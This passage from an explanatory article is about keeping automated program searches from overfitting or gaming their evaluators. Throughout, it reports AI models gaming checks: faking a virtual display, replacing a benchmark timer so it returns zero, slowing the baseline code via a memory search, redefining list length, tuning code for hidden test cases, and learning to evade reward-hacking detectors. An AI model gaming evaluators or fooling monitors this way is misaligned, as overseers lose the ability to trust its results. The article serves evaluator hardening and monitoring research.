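To test the effect of the disclosures, Gallego ran new searches on the three affected tasks, with and without the hidden configuration in the instructions. Four of the nine winning kernels from the searches with the disclosure had a special path for the hidden configuration because the prompt had named it. All four paths disappeared in the searches without it. On one task, where the hidden setting is a standard hash length, GPT-5.5 still tuned its kernel for that setting, but it tuned for the other lengths too.

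The effect on speed is less clear. Seven of the nine kernels passed the hidden test with the disclosure and eight passed without it. On a task from the Kyber encryption standard, GPT-5.5's speed-up on the hidden test fell from 2.31 to 0.68 when Gallego removed the disclosure, which Gallego takes as evidence that the leak had hidden a failure to generalise. But Gemini's speed-up on the same task rose from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus 4.7 went from wrong output to a speed-up of 2.29. With one search per model in each condition, these changes could be due to chance. The disappearance of the special paths is stronger evidence, because those paths contained unusual constants that no model wrote without having seen them.

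The main experiment also used only one search for each combination of task and model, and only one type of chip, Apple's M1 Pro. Gallego repeated three of Opus 4.7's searches. The sumcheck search again produced a kernel that failed to transfer, with a hidden speed-up of 0.89, but the code was different and had no branch on d. A hashing search again produced a kernel that transferred fully. The multiplication search produced no win, so Gallego could not check whether its earlier failure to transfer would recur.

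Language models labelled the failures, so the counts are somewhat uncertain. A second model that did not see the original labels gave the same label in 15 of 21 cases, and agreed on whether the result was benign in 18.

The experiment supports the assumption that programs can recognise their test cases, but it doesn't test the formula for r. The three configurations were hand-picked rather than randomly sampled, and the feedback listed them by name, so the models didn't need to infer anything from the scores.

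### The reusable holdout

Usual statistical guarantees require someone to choose the analysis before examining the data, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *The Reusable Holdout*, point out. Their remedy lets an analyst adapt to the results while revealing very little about the holdout. The procedure, called Thresholdout, works like this:

1. It calculates a candidate's average score on the training set, which the analyst can see, and on the holdout, which the analyst can't.
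2. If the averages differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the candidate passed.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of about 4 points, a scheduler that scores 74 on the open workloads and 73 on the hidden ones would get the answer 74. One that scores 80 and 71 would get an answer near 71 and use up one unit of the budget.

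When Dwork and colleagues repeated their coin-toss experiment with Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted the holdout, and the reported accuracy was correct to within about 4 percentage points. In another experiment, where 20 of the 10,000 attributes did carry information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

In theory, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few candidates overfit. But for 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, an accuracy of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a 5% risk, the theorem requires about 17 million cases. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they chose less strict settings for their experiments, which needed only 10,000 holdout cases.

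They also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions and stops after a set number of "yes" answers. The analyst asks whether a candidate has overfitted, so most answers should be "no". With 1,000 questions and at most ten "yes" answers, there are at most 1,000¹⁰ possible records, or about 100 bits of feedback. By the tree argument, fewer than 4,000 cases are then enough for the same accuracy and risk. But the analyst doesn't get a corrected score when a candidate fails.

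Both methods work best when overfitting is rare. A long hill-climb on the open workloads would probably widen the gap between open and hidden scores for many candidates and soon use up the budget.

### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a method for machine-learning competitions, where participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The paper also shows how a participant can climb an ordinary leaderboard without learning anything about the task. The participant submits random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each list kept agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels, submitting 400 random lists gives a score of about 57%, and submitting 4,000 gives about 71%. The combined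 list is still right only half the time on any other labels.

The Ladder prevents most of this by publishing a new score only when it beats the participant's previous best by a minimum step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the best score is 72 and the step is 1 point, a submission that scores 72.6 is reported as 72. One that scores 73.4 is reported as 73, because the Ladder also rounds new scores to the nearest step.

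For scores from 0 to 1 and a step of η, the published score can rise only about 1/η times. A complete record of the feedback needs only the submissions that raised it and the values they reached. After t submissions, this takes at most

(1/η + 2) × log₂(4t/η)

bits. With a step of 0.05 and 1,000 submissions, that is 358 bits, whereas 1,000 scores with five decimal places could carry up to about 16,600.

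Blum and Hardt apply the tree argument to this shorter record and prove that the Ladder's error after k submissions on n cases is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). An ordinary leaderboard's error can grow like √(k/n). Ignoring constant factors, going from 100 to 1,000 submissions on 4,000 cases raises √(k/n) from 0.16 to 0.50, but raises the Ladder's term only from about 0.10 to 0.12. They also prove that no method can do better than the order of √(log k / n).

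The best step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each test case, and requires the average improvement to be at least one standard error. In their simulated attack on 4,000 labels, an ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while this version's bias stayed about as small as the bias from picking the best of the random lists.

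They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition on Kaggle. The rankings barely changed, with only a few swaps in the top ten. The competition had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to rankings that are already reliable, but not that it improves them.

The guarantee weakens if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of cases needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several program searches that share a database pose the same problem, because each can build on what the others' scores reveal about the test cases. Forty searches that share nothing weaken the guarantee much less, because they only multiply the number of possible candidates by forty, which is equivalent to about five extra bits.

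The Ladder also suits hill-climbing better than it suits AlphaEvolve. Hill-climbing depends only on whether a candidate beat the current best, while AlphaEvolve uses the scores of many programs to choose parents and inspirations. Hiding every score below the current best would remove much of that information.

### Why reuse often does little harm

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years with less overfitting than the theory allows. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested one explanation using research agents based on Claude Opus. They suspected that successful strategies are short and conventional, and therefore contain little information about the particular test cases.

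On eight data sets, including census records, text and images, an agent developed a model and repeatedly checked it on a validation set. A second agent then received the training data and a description of the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). With only 32 tokens, the second agent largely reproduced the original performance. One strategy for training a language model included about 30 non-default choices, yet a description of it still worked at 16 tokens, though not at 8.

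In another experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model had improved on the best so far. They did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. This is encouraging for one-bit feedback, but these agents could still measure their progress in detail on the training data. A search for a mathematical construction often has no such second source of information.

One-bit feedback also allows a useful guarantee. With 50 queries and at most seven improvements, there are only about 14 million ways to reach the seventh, compared with 2⁴⁹ possible sequences of answers to the queries after the first. For 5,000 test cases and a 5% overall risk that the guarantee fails, the reported accuracy is then correct to within 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

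The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. These gains disappeared when a new agent had only a short description to work from.

The tree argument helps explain the contrast with the GPU kernels. In their main experiments, Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation examples for most tasks and did not give the agents access to them. Gallego's tasks had three configurations each, which were visible to the models, and the models could write code for each one.

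### What fixing the seeds does

Fixing the seed turns noise into test-case error, and a hill-climber can then build up that error just as it does with fixed workloads.

Suppose the 100 tie-breaking rules make no difference on average, but on any one seed each option raises or lowers the score by 0.1 points. With a new seed for every test, an option that gained 0.1 points last time is as likely to lose 0.1 points as to gain them next time, so these gains can't build up. With one fixed seed, the hill-climber can collect all of them and finish 10 points too high. Rerunning the winner on that seed gives the same score, so a team could easily believe the gain is real.

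Using several fixed seeds reduces the problem, because an option that helps on one seed may hurt on another. If the evaluator averages over a fixed set, the hill-climber can gain this much without improving the scheduler:

| Fixed seeds | False gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points |
| 16 | about 2 points |
| 100 | about 0.8 points |

Trying more rules would allow a larger false gain, so a set of seeds that is large enough for a short search may be too small for a long one.

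Fixed random inputs can also weaken tests of correctness. Gallego's evaluator checks the Fourier transform on one fixed random input for each size. A kernel that had stored the right answers for those inputs would pass without calculating the transform, although Gallego reports no kernel that did so.

A team can still compare candidates on shared seeds if it replaces the seeds from time to time. It can then estimate the false gain so far by running both the incumbent and the starting program on the new seeds. If the incumbent led the starting program by 10 points on the old seeds and leads by 7 on the new ones, about 3 points of its lead probably came from fitting the old seeds.

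## Building an evaluator that is harder to exploit

Someone has to find and correct the flaw in a faulty evaluator's code, because new workloads and seeds won't repair it. They should preferably do this before the search starts, since a later fix makes every earlier score out of date.

### Conditions, arithmetic and failures

The first step is to write down every condition a valid solution must meet, including those that no person would think of breaking. For example, Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on the problem of placing 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A valid answer has exactly 26 circles, all inside the square, with no overlaps and no negative radii. Every coordinate and radius must be a finite number.

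That last condition matters because computers have a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Any test of whether NaN is less than, greater than or equal to a number returns false. Suppose the evaluator rejects two circles if the distance between their centres is less than the sum of their radii. Circles with NaN centres then pass, however large they are. If the evaluator accepts two circles only when the distance is at least the sum of the radii, circles with NaN centres fail. The second rule is therefore safer, although the two are equivalent for ordinary numbers.

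Exact arithmetic removes the need for a tolerance here. Every finite number that a computer stores in the usual format is a fraction, so the evaluator can check

(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)²

without any rounding. If rounding in the candidate's own code has left tiny overlaps, a conservative evaluator can shrink the circles before checking. Taking 10⁻⁹ off each radius removes any overlap of up to 2 × 10⁻⁹ and lowers the total by only 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, so the score belongs to a packing that really is valid.

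Google Cloud calls a hard gate for correctness the primary defence against gaming. Crashes, timeouts and missing output should all fail at that gate. The evaluator needs to time the candidate from outside its process, because a program can't report a timeout while it is hung. Allowing one retry is reasonable, since machines sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the candidate.

### Attacking the evaluator first

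Builders can then submit answers that should score nothing, such as an empty file, a constant, or a good schedule with one job removed. They can also randomly shuffle the sample submission supplied with a task and submit the result. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which describes how a model was trained to do machine-learning tasks, reports that models did this. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts past exploits into eight recurring flaws and turns them into a checklist for designers of AI agent tests.

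A checklist covers only known flaws, so Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, used language models to look for new ones. They first gave three leading models 1,968 programming tasks and told them to pass without doing the work. The models could not read the scoring code but still found exploits for 323 tasks (16%). One task was to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Models passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process, or by replacing the command that lists the resolutions with a script that printed them. Fixing any one of these flaws would have left the other two.

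Their remedy repeats three steps:

1. A "hacker" model tries to pass without solving the task.
2. A "fixer" model changes the evaluator to block the exploit.
3. A "solver" attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver still passes.

Hackers in the full version could read the scoring code, and fixers working on different tasks shared their repairs. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on KernelBench with Gemini 3 Flash, then tested the result with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. They counted an attack as successful if it produced a false speed-up of at least 12×.

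| KernelBench evaluator | Published exploits that worked | Gemini 3.1 Pro's own exploits that worked | Honest kernels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Hacker couldn't read the code, no shared repairs | 52% | 20% | 98% |
| Full loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full loop, then loosened | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The third row describes an evaluator that rejects everything. To save compute, the team had used a fixed reference solution as the solver. That solution never called the standard PyTorch function for loading custom kernels, so nothing stopped the fixers from blocking the function, even though legitimate kernels need it. The team then had a model loosen the rules that were too strict. A builder should therefore test the evaluator on several good solutions written in different ways, as well as on bad ones.

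An attacker's failure to find more exploits can be weak evidence that an evaluator is secure. In the second row, the loop stopped after two rounds because Gemini 3 Flash found no more exploits, yet Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded in 61% of its own attacks, the same as against the original evaluator. The 0% result also has limits, because false speed-ups below 12 times did not count and hackers who could read the code were still finding new exploits when the full loop ended.

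Results were weaker on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of varied command-line jobs. Published exploits succeeded 39% of the time, down from 50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks succeeded 17% of the time, down from 39%. The share of honest solutions accepted also fell, from 76% to 65%. Some tasks can't have a sound evaluator. One requires overwriting a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the test environment this looks the same as ordinary deletion.

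### Keeping candidates away from the scoring code

AlphaEvolve can edit only the marked part of a program, and the customer runs the evaluator. Google Cloud recommends checking that all code outside the marks is unchanged, and keeping the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model never sees. These steps protect the evaluator's file and make it harder to tailor code to a particular check. But if the evaluator loads a candidate into its own process, the candidate can still change the evaluator's functions in memory.

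Zhong and colleagues describe two exploits of this kind. KernelBench timed kernels with Python's time.perf_counter function, and a candidate could replace it with a version that always returns zero, which makes any kernel appear infinitely fast. Another candidate searched the computer's memory for the baseline PyTorch code and made that code do unnecessary work before each timed run. The evaluator reported a 93,862-fold speed-up.

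Google Cloud also advises customers to parse each candidate's code and reject it if it uses features that most solutions don't need, such as sys, os, inspect, eval, exec, getattr and setattr. Both exploits could get past a ban on just these names. Replacing the timer requires only the time module and an ordinary assignment, and the memory search used the gc module. A list of permitted modules is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also excludes modules that nobody thought to ban.

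Even strict limits on which modules a program can import may not stop an exploit written in basic Python. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments. One mathematician reported a program that defined its own type of list and redefined "length" for it. When fitting spheres around a central sphere, for instance, such a list could contain ten spheres but return a length of 600.

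The evaluator should run the candidate in a separate process and accept only plain numbers from it, written as text. It then builds its own list and counts the entries itself. Text is safer than Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program loads the file. *BenchShield* (2026), which examined how agents exploit evaluators, identifies this as a recurring flaw. It also found that ordinary logs almost never show whether an attempted exploit affected the score, so builders need to inspect the evaluator in advance and record what happens while it runs.

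When a check finds forbidden code, Google Cloud advises returning no score, which makes AlphaEvolve ignore the program. This is a good way to handle a suspected exploit because it keeps the code from being used as an example for later proposals.

### Repeated runs and fixed seeds

Google Cloud suggests running each function twice on the same input and rejecting it if the outputs differ. This catches many, but not all, programs that rely on a lucky random result. A program that picks one of ten answers at random passes 10% of the time. A program that sets its own random seed always passes. So does one that stores its first answer and repeats it, unless the second run starts in a new process. The test would also reject legitimate randomised methods unless the evaluator supplies the seed.

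Google Cloud lists fixed seeds as a defence against exploits of the evaluator. They let anyone reproduce a suspicious score exactly, and they stop a candidate from improving its score by being tested again. But a candidate that exploits a rounding flaw or a missing check also gets the same score every time. Fixed seeds can even make cheating easier, because a candidate that can predict the random inputs can calculate the answers before timing starts. The KernelBench evaluator that Zhong and colleagues hardened uses unpredictable seeds for this reason.

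The two approaches are compatible. The evaluator can draw a secret seed for each batch of candidates, log it, and keep it outside the candidates' processes. Every candidate in the batch, including the rerun incumbent, then gets the same inputs, and the team can reproduce any score later.

### Implausible results and measures outside the score

A short calculation can often show that scores above a certain limit are impossible. In the circle problem, the areas of the circles can't add up to more than 1, the area of the square. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all 26 circles are equal, so it can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. The evaluator should reject any higher score and save the program for someone to read.

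Google Cloud similarly advises checking the running time, because a program that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded the answer. Such a short running time is a reason to look at the code, not proof of cheating, since some good algorithms are that fast. The check can also miss a cheating program that waits a second before it returns its answer.

Detecting smaller exploits requires other evidence. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which covers thousands of attempts by agents to optimise code, describes the central failure as one in which an easily computed measure rises while the true objective doesn't improve or even gets worse. A team can detect this by recording measures that the search doesn't optimise. For the data-centre scheduler, these could include the number of jobs that finish and the peak memory on each machine. If the score rises from 72 to 90 while the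 number of finished jobs falls by half, something is wrong with the score.

The search must not receive these measures. AlphaEvolve uses every metric that the evaluator returns, so the team should write these measures to a separate log instead. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends deciding in advance what to do if independent evidence contradicts the score. Otherwise it is tempting to explain away a warning about a record-breaking result.

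### Reviewers that read the set-up or the code

The mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study had a "critique agent", a language model that read the problem description, starting program and evaluator before each search. Its prompt listed exploits that the AlphaEvolve team had already seen, and the agent checked whether the set-up allowed any of them. Users could also test the set-up on a small scale before a full search.

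The participants found the critique agent helpful, but exploits remained common. One said that often, when a search seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". Participants usually started with short searches, closed the loopholes these revealed and only then ran the search for days. Bäuerle and colleagues did not compare searches with and without the agent, and they acknowledge that they have limited evidence that it works.

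Vesper's reviewer instead reads every candidate after scoring and keeps suspected exploits from becoming parents. Ishibashi and colleagues ran two searches under each condition, all with the same budget of 40 million tokens. These are the best valid results:

| Model that wrote the programs | Access to earlier attempts | Candidates flagged | Best result with reviewer | Best result without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
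| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that the reviewer helped the stronger model. The best valid result was lower with the reviewer in three of the four comparisons and the same in the fourth. Reviewing used part of the token budget, so searches with the reviewer tried 3–25% fewer programs. With only two searches per condition, luck could also explain the differences.

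Without the reviewer, the stronger model's highest recorded score was above ten billion. Ishibashi and colleagues excluded every score above 3 afterwards, but checking scores against the limit of 2.88 would have caught the same programs during the search with almost no extra work. A reviewer is more useful on problems where nobody can calculate such a limit. The searches still found excellent packings, so an exploit doesn't always ruin a search.

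*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a reviewer changing the course of a search. An agent at Meta was writing test questions for other agents, and the search favoured questions that those agents failed. Impossible questions score well on this measure, so a language model also reviewed each version for flaws. The fifth version had the best score so far, but the reviewer judged it infeasible. The search went back to the third version and later produced one that scored even higher and passed review.

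### How well reviewers find exploits

The same paper introduced HackBench, which Meta released in October 2026 to test how well language models find cheating in records of AI agents doing machine-learning research. In 41 of its 169 records, the agent cheated unprompted. For the other 128, a language model inserted commands that cheat into ordinary records and changed later output to match. The median record has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which cheats. In one example, an agent sped up a language-model server by making it return dummy text whenever it was being benchmarked.

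The reviewer must list the commands that cheat. Precision is the share of listed commands that really cheat, and recall is the share of cheating commands that it lists. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the eight models, Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average precision of 69.68%, recall of 72.64% and F1 of 64.88. GLM-5.2 had the lowest F1, at 32.33.

An F1 of about 65 can understate how useful a reviewer is to someone who only needs to know whether a run involved cheating. If a record has one cheating command and the reviewer lists it along with one innocent command, its F1 is 67 even though it caught the cheat. Reading one candidate program is also easier than reading a million characters. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer that read short programs for a known kind of cheat approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) similarly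 found in *EvilGenie* that a language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that held-out tests added little.

HackBench can't measure false alarms on honest work, because every record contains a cheat. False alarms can outnumber real detections when exploits are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are exploits, and a reviewer catches 7 of them but also flags 5% of the honest programs. It flags about 57 candidates, about 50 of which are honest. Rejecting 5% of the honest candidates does little harm if they are a random selection, but much more if the reviewer tends to flag unusual programs, since a real breakthrough may look like an exploit.

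### When a search adapts to its reviewer

Once a reviewer helps decide which candidates survive, the search also selects for exploits that the reviewer misses. How much this matters depends on whether the reviewer's misses follow a pattern.

Suppose a search produces ten exploits of each of five kinds, and two reviewers each catch 40 of the 50. One misses ten at random, while the other misses all ten of one kind, such as exploits with a comment that makes them look legitimate. The missed exploits have high scores, so the search uses them as parents, and their descendants inherit their features. The first reviewer will still catch about 80% of these descendants, but the second will catch almost none.

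In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on programming problems. The model could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests, and it lost reward whenever a detector flagged its answer. Most training runs still ended in cheating. With a language model as the detector, the share of cheats followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%. Simulated detectors that made random errors worked as well as the language model detector or better, even when they were right only 70% of the time.

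Adding a second detector of the same type may not help much. The original detector's accuracy fell by 43% during training, and the accuracy of three other language models not used in training fell by 30–34% on the same answers. When the detector was a language model, discarding the answers it flagged, which is closer to what Vesper does, was no better than having no detector. Larger models were harder to fool.

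*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports better results with detectors that read a model's internal activity. When the detector was used only to change the reward, cheating stayed low in all three training runs, and afterwards the detector still recognised nearly all of a fixed set of cheating answers. When training adjusted the model directly to lower the detector's reading, the detector stopped raising alarms. The fixed set doesn't test whether a model has learned new ways to cheat, but the low cheating rate suggests that using a detector in the reward doesn't always fail.

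A program search optimises less strongly against its reviewer than training does. It leaves the language model unchanged and can involve fewer candidates. Klarna had nearly 6,000, whereas Wong and colleagues scored about 100,000 answers in each programming run. But a misleading comment can still pass from a parent program to its children, so it makes sense to remove comments before the review and keep the reviewer's verdicts out of later prompts. It also helps to have people read some of the candidates that passed.

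The most lasting way to use a detected exploit is to repair the evaluator with a fixed rule that rejects programs of that kind. The team must then rescore the programs already in the database. Otherwise the old exploit keeps its high score, and the search keeps using it as a parent for new programs.

### Proof checkers

For some problems, a proof can replace both test cases and reviewers. The user writes a precise statement in a formal language such as Lean, and the candidate supplies a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. A proof that a sorting program works covers every possible input, so there is no test-case error or noise. Persuasive comments can't affect the result because the kernel checks only the proof.

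Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", which produces only a warning, or add a new assumption and reason from it. Lean can list the assumptions a proof relies on, but the evaluator must still check that all of them are permitted and that the candidate has not changed the statement.

No checker can verify that the formal statement expresses what its author meant. If the statement requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, GenProg's empty list satisfies it. The definitions can cause errors that are harder to notice. Suppose a user wants to prove that a scheduler never overfills a machine, and states this as "free memory is never below zero". If the user represents memory with Lean's natural numbers, the theorem is true of every scheduler, because these numbers have no negatives and Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. With integers, the same statement would be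 false for any scheduler that overfills a machine.

A statement therefore needs the same tests as any other evaluator. Its author can try to prove that a known good solution satisfies it and that several bad ones don't. Someone else should also read the statement, which is usually much quicker than reading the proof.

Like other pass-or-fail tests, a proof checker gives no credit for near misses, so one option is to search with an ordinary score and require proofs only for the most promising candidates. A proof also covers only the statement being proved. It can show that a scheduler never exceeds the memory limits in a model of the data centre, but not that the model matches the real machines or that the scheduler will save computing power on next month's jobs.

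## Choosing and reporting the winner

Even with a sound evaluator, the top candidate in a search usually owes part of its score to lucky seeds and a good fit to the test cases. A team should find out how much of the gain is real before it deploys the candidate or publishes a number. One procedure has six steps:

1. Stop the search and freeze a shortlist, such as the five highest-scoring candidates that pass every validity check.
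2. Retest them and the starting program on seeds that the search never used.
3. Choose the candidate with the best retest score.
4. Test that candidate once, on cases that played no part in the search or the retest.
5. Find out how it works by reading its code and undoing its edits one at a time.
6. Report the result of the single final test with its uncertainty, and state how many candidates and runs the search used.

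The winner's retest score can't be used as the reported score because the winner's curse affects it too. Suppose five finalists are equally good and each one's score has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds. Averaging over 16 new seeds reduces the noise to 0.75 points, but the highest of the five averages will still be about 1.16 × 0.75 = 0.87 points too high. A final test of only the chosen scheduler, on new seeds, doesn't have this bias.

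### How much the final choice matters

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured how much agents lose by choosing the wrong final solution. Their agents had 24 hours for each of 22 Kaggle machine-learning competitions from the MLE-bench benchmark. Each agent wrote many programs, scored them on validation data and submitted the one with the highest score. The submission earned a medal if it scored well enough on a separate test set.

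If the agents had submitted the program with the highest test score instead, the share of their attempts that won a medal would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher. For two of the search methods, using test scores throughout the search gave no further benefit, so the whole loss came from the final choice. For the simpler greedy methods, choosing the final program by test score recovered more than 60% of the loss.

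These figures overstate what a better selection method could achieve, because picking the program with the highest test score partly rewards luck on the test set, and medals are based on that same test set. Another result is overstated for the same reason. Agents gained about 10% when they submitted their top three programs by validation score and only the best one counted, but a company that must deploy one program has no test scores to use in choosing among the three.

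### Cases that a model can't guess

A language model can often guess how a team will extend a series of test cases. After sizes of 32, 64 and 128, for instance, the obvious next test is 256. GPT-5.5 tuned its code for a standard hash length that was no longer in Gallego's instructions.

It is safer to draw the final cases at random after the search ends, from the full range that users need. For the scheduler, these could be days from the data centre's records that the proposer never had access to. If the test questions are public, the model may also have learned the answers in training. To avoid this, *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses competitions that opened after its model's training data ended.

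The final test must measure performance as well as validity. A test of correctness alone would have passed most of Gallego's kernels whose gains failed to transfer.

The team can use these cases only once. If it resumes the search after a disappointing result, it has already learned something about them, so it needs new cases to test the next winner.

### How many seeds

The number of seeds depends on the smallest difference the team wants to detect. A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test detects a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time and wrongly reports a difference between equally good programs 5% of the time. For two programs tested on separate seeds, the number of seeds per program is

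n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the true difference. The 1.96 sets how many standard errors the measured difference must reach to count as real at the 5% level. The 0.84 adds enough distance for a true difference to reach that threshold 80% of the time. With σ at 3 points, the formula gives:

| True difference | In standard deviations | Seeds per scheduler |
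|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1 | 16 |
| 1.5 points | 0.5 | 63 |
| 1 point | 0.33 | 142 |
| 0.8 points | 0.27 | 221 |

Sharing seeds reduces these numbers, to a fifth if the scores have a correlation of 0.8. The formula is too optimistic with fewer than about ten seeds, because so few results give a poor estimate of σ.

The same formula applies when comparing search methods, except that each "seed" is a complete run. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two methods takes about 16 runs of each.

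### A gain of 3 points that shrinks to 0.8

Suppose the starting scheduler keeps 72% of capacity in use. A search tries 1,000 candidates on three workloads with ten seeds each, and the best one scores 75%. Even if every candidate were only as good as the starting scheduler, the best of the 1,000 would lead it by about 3 points through luck alone.

The team freezes the top five and retests them, along with the starting scheduler, on the same workloads with 40 new seeds:

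| Scheduler | Lead during the search | Lead on new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| M | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| N | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| P | 2.7 | −0.1 |
| Q | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| R | 2.6 | 0.2 |

The team chooses N. Its lead of 1.3 points is probably still too high. If the five were equally good and their scores had a correlation of 0.8 on shared seeds, the largest lead would be about 0.25 points too high. N may also suit the three workloads that the search used better than it suits others.

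For the final test, the team draws 60 other days at random from the past year and runs N and the starting scheduler on each, with one new seed per day. N's lead averages 0.8 points, and the 60 daily differences have a standard deviation of 2.4. The standard error is 2.4/√60 = 0.31, so the 95% confidence interval is 0.8 ± 0.62, or about 0.2 to 1.4 points.

N is therefore probably better than the starting scheduler, but by much less than it appeared during the search. If replacing the scheduler is worthwhile only for a gain of at least half a point, the result doesn't show whether to replace it. The team should choose the number of days in advance, because adding days until the interval looks good is another way of selecting a lucky result. Sixty days give 80% power to detect a gain of about 0.9 points.

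### Requiring two noise units

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes an automated research system with a similar retest. A language model adjusted the training of small neural networks that steer a simulated spacecraft. The spacecraft had to meet a target in one task and dock without entering a forbidden zone in the other. Jain and Linares first trained a baseline network with ten seeds to measure the noise. When the search ended, they retrained its best few configurations with ten new seeds. They promoted a configuration only if its average beat the baseline's by at least two standard deviations and it met the safety rules on every seed.

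The retest changed the winner in both tasks. In docking, where a lower score is better, the best single result was 0.33, from a network 128 units wide. With new seeds, that configuration averaged 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A network 256 units wide averaged 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so it became the winner. The baseline averaged 8.45, and the 95% interval for the improvement was 6.97 to 9.18.

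Jain and Linares report the winner's score from the same retest they used to choose it, but the improvement is so large that any selection bias hardly matters. The rule is too strict for small gains because it uses the standard deviation between single seeds, which doesn't shrink as the number of seeds grows. For the scheduler it would require a gain of 6 points, so N would fail however many days the team tested. With ten seeds for each configuration, a real gain of one standard deviation would pass only about 1% of the time.

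They then undid the winner's edits one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In docking, only training on more example flights and training for longer did. A configuration with just these two changes still beat the baseline by about five standard deviations, so the wider network was not the main reason for the gain.

Undoing edits one at a time can also mislead. In the meeting task, four edits seemed useless individually, but undoing all four raised the average error from 0.101 to 0.192 metres. A simplified program is a new candidate, so it needs its own retest. Jain and Linares retested theirs and kept the full version.

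### SIREN's repeated splits

Sometimes there are too few cases for separate retests and final tests. SIREN, the reporting method that Zhang and colleagues developed for language-model prompts, uses each case for both purposes, but never in the same calculation:

1. Freeze the shortlist of prompts when tuning ends, and collect questions that the tuning never used.
2. Split the questions at random into two halves.
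3. Score every prompt on one half, and turn the scores into weights, with more weight for higher scores.
4. Score every prompt on the other half, and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in their experiments, and average the results.

SIREN calculates a confidence interval by randomly changing the influence of each question 2,000 times. The calculation accounts for each question's effect on both the weights and the scores, but it doesn't rerun the tuning or the prompts.

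The result estimates how well the weighted choice would perform on new questions, which can differ a lot from the best prompt's performance. Suppose two prompts get 60% and 50% of questions right. Under the standard setting, the better one gets a weight of 52.5%, so SIREN's target is about 55%, although a team that deploys the better prompt will get 60%.

A sharper setting would put nearly all the weight on the better prompt, but the mathematical guarantee needs weights that change smoothly with the scores. In a simulation with nearly tied prompts, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time when the method always picked the top scorer, compared with 93.7–96.0% with smooth weights. The guarantee also assumes that the questions are a large random sample of those users will ask, and that the shortlist was fixed before anyone used those questions.

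In their tests on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark that supplied the mathematics and law questions, Zhang and colleagues combined eleven models with two subjects, two tuning methods and four budgets. For each of the 176 combinations, they asked whether the tuned system was better than the default:

| | Score of the top prompt | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, judged by the weighted choice | 109 of 176 | 167 of 176 |
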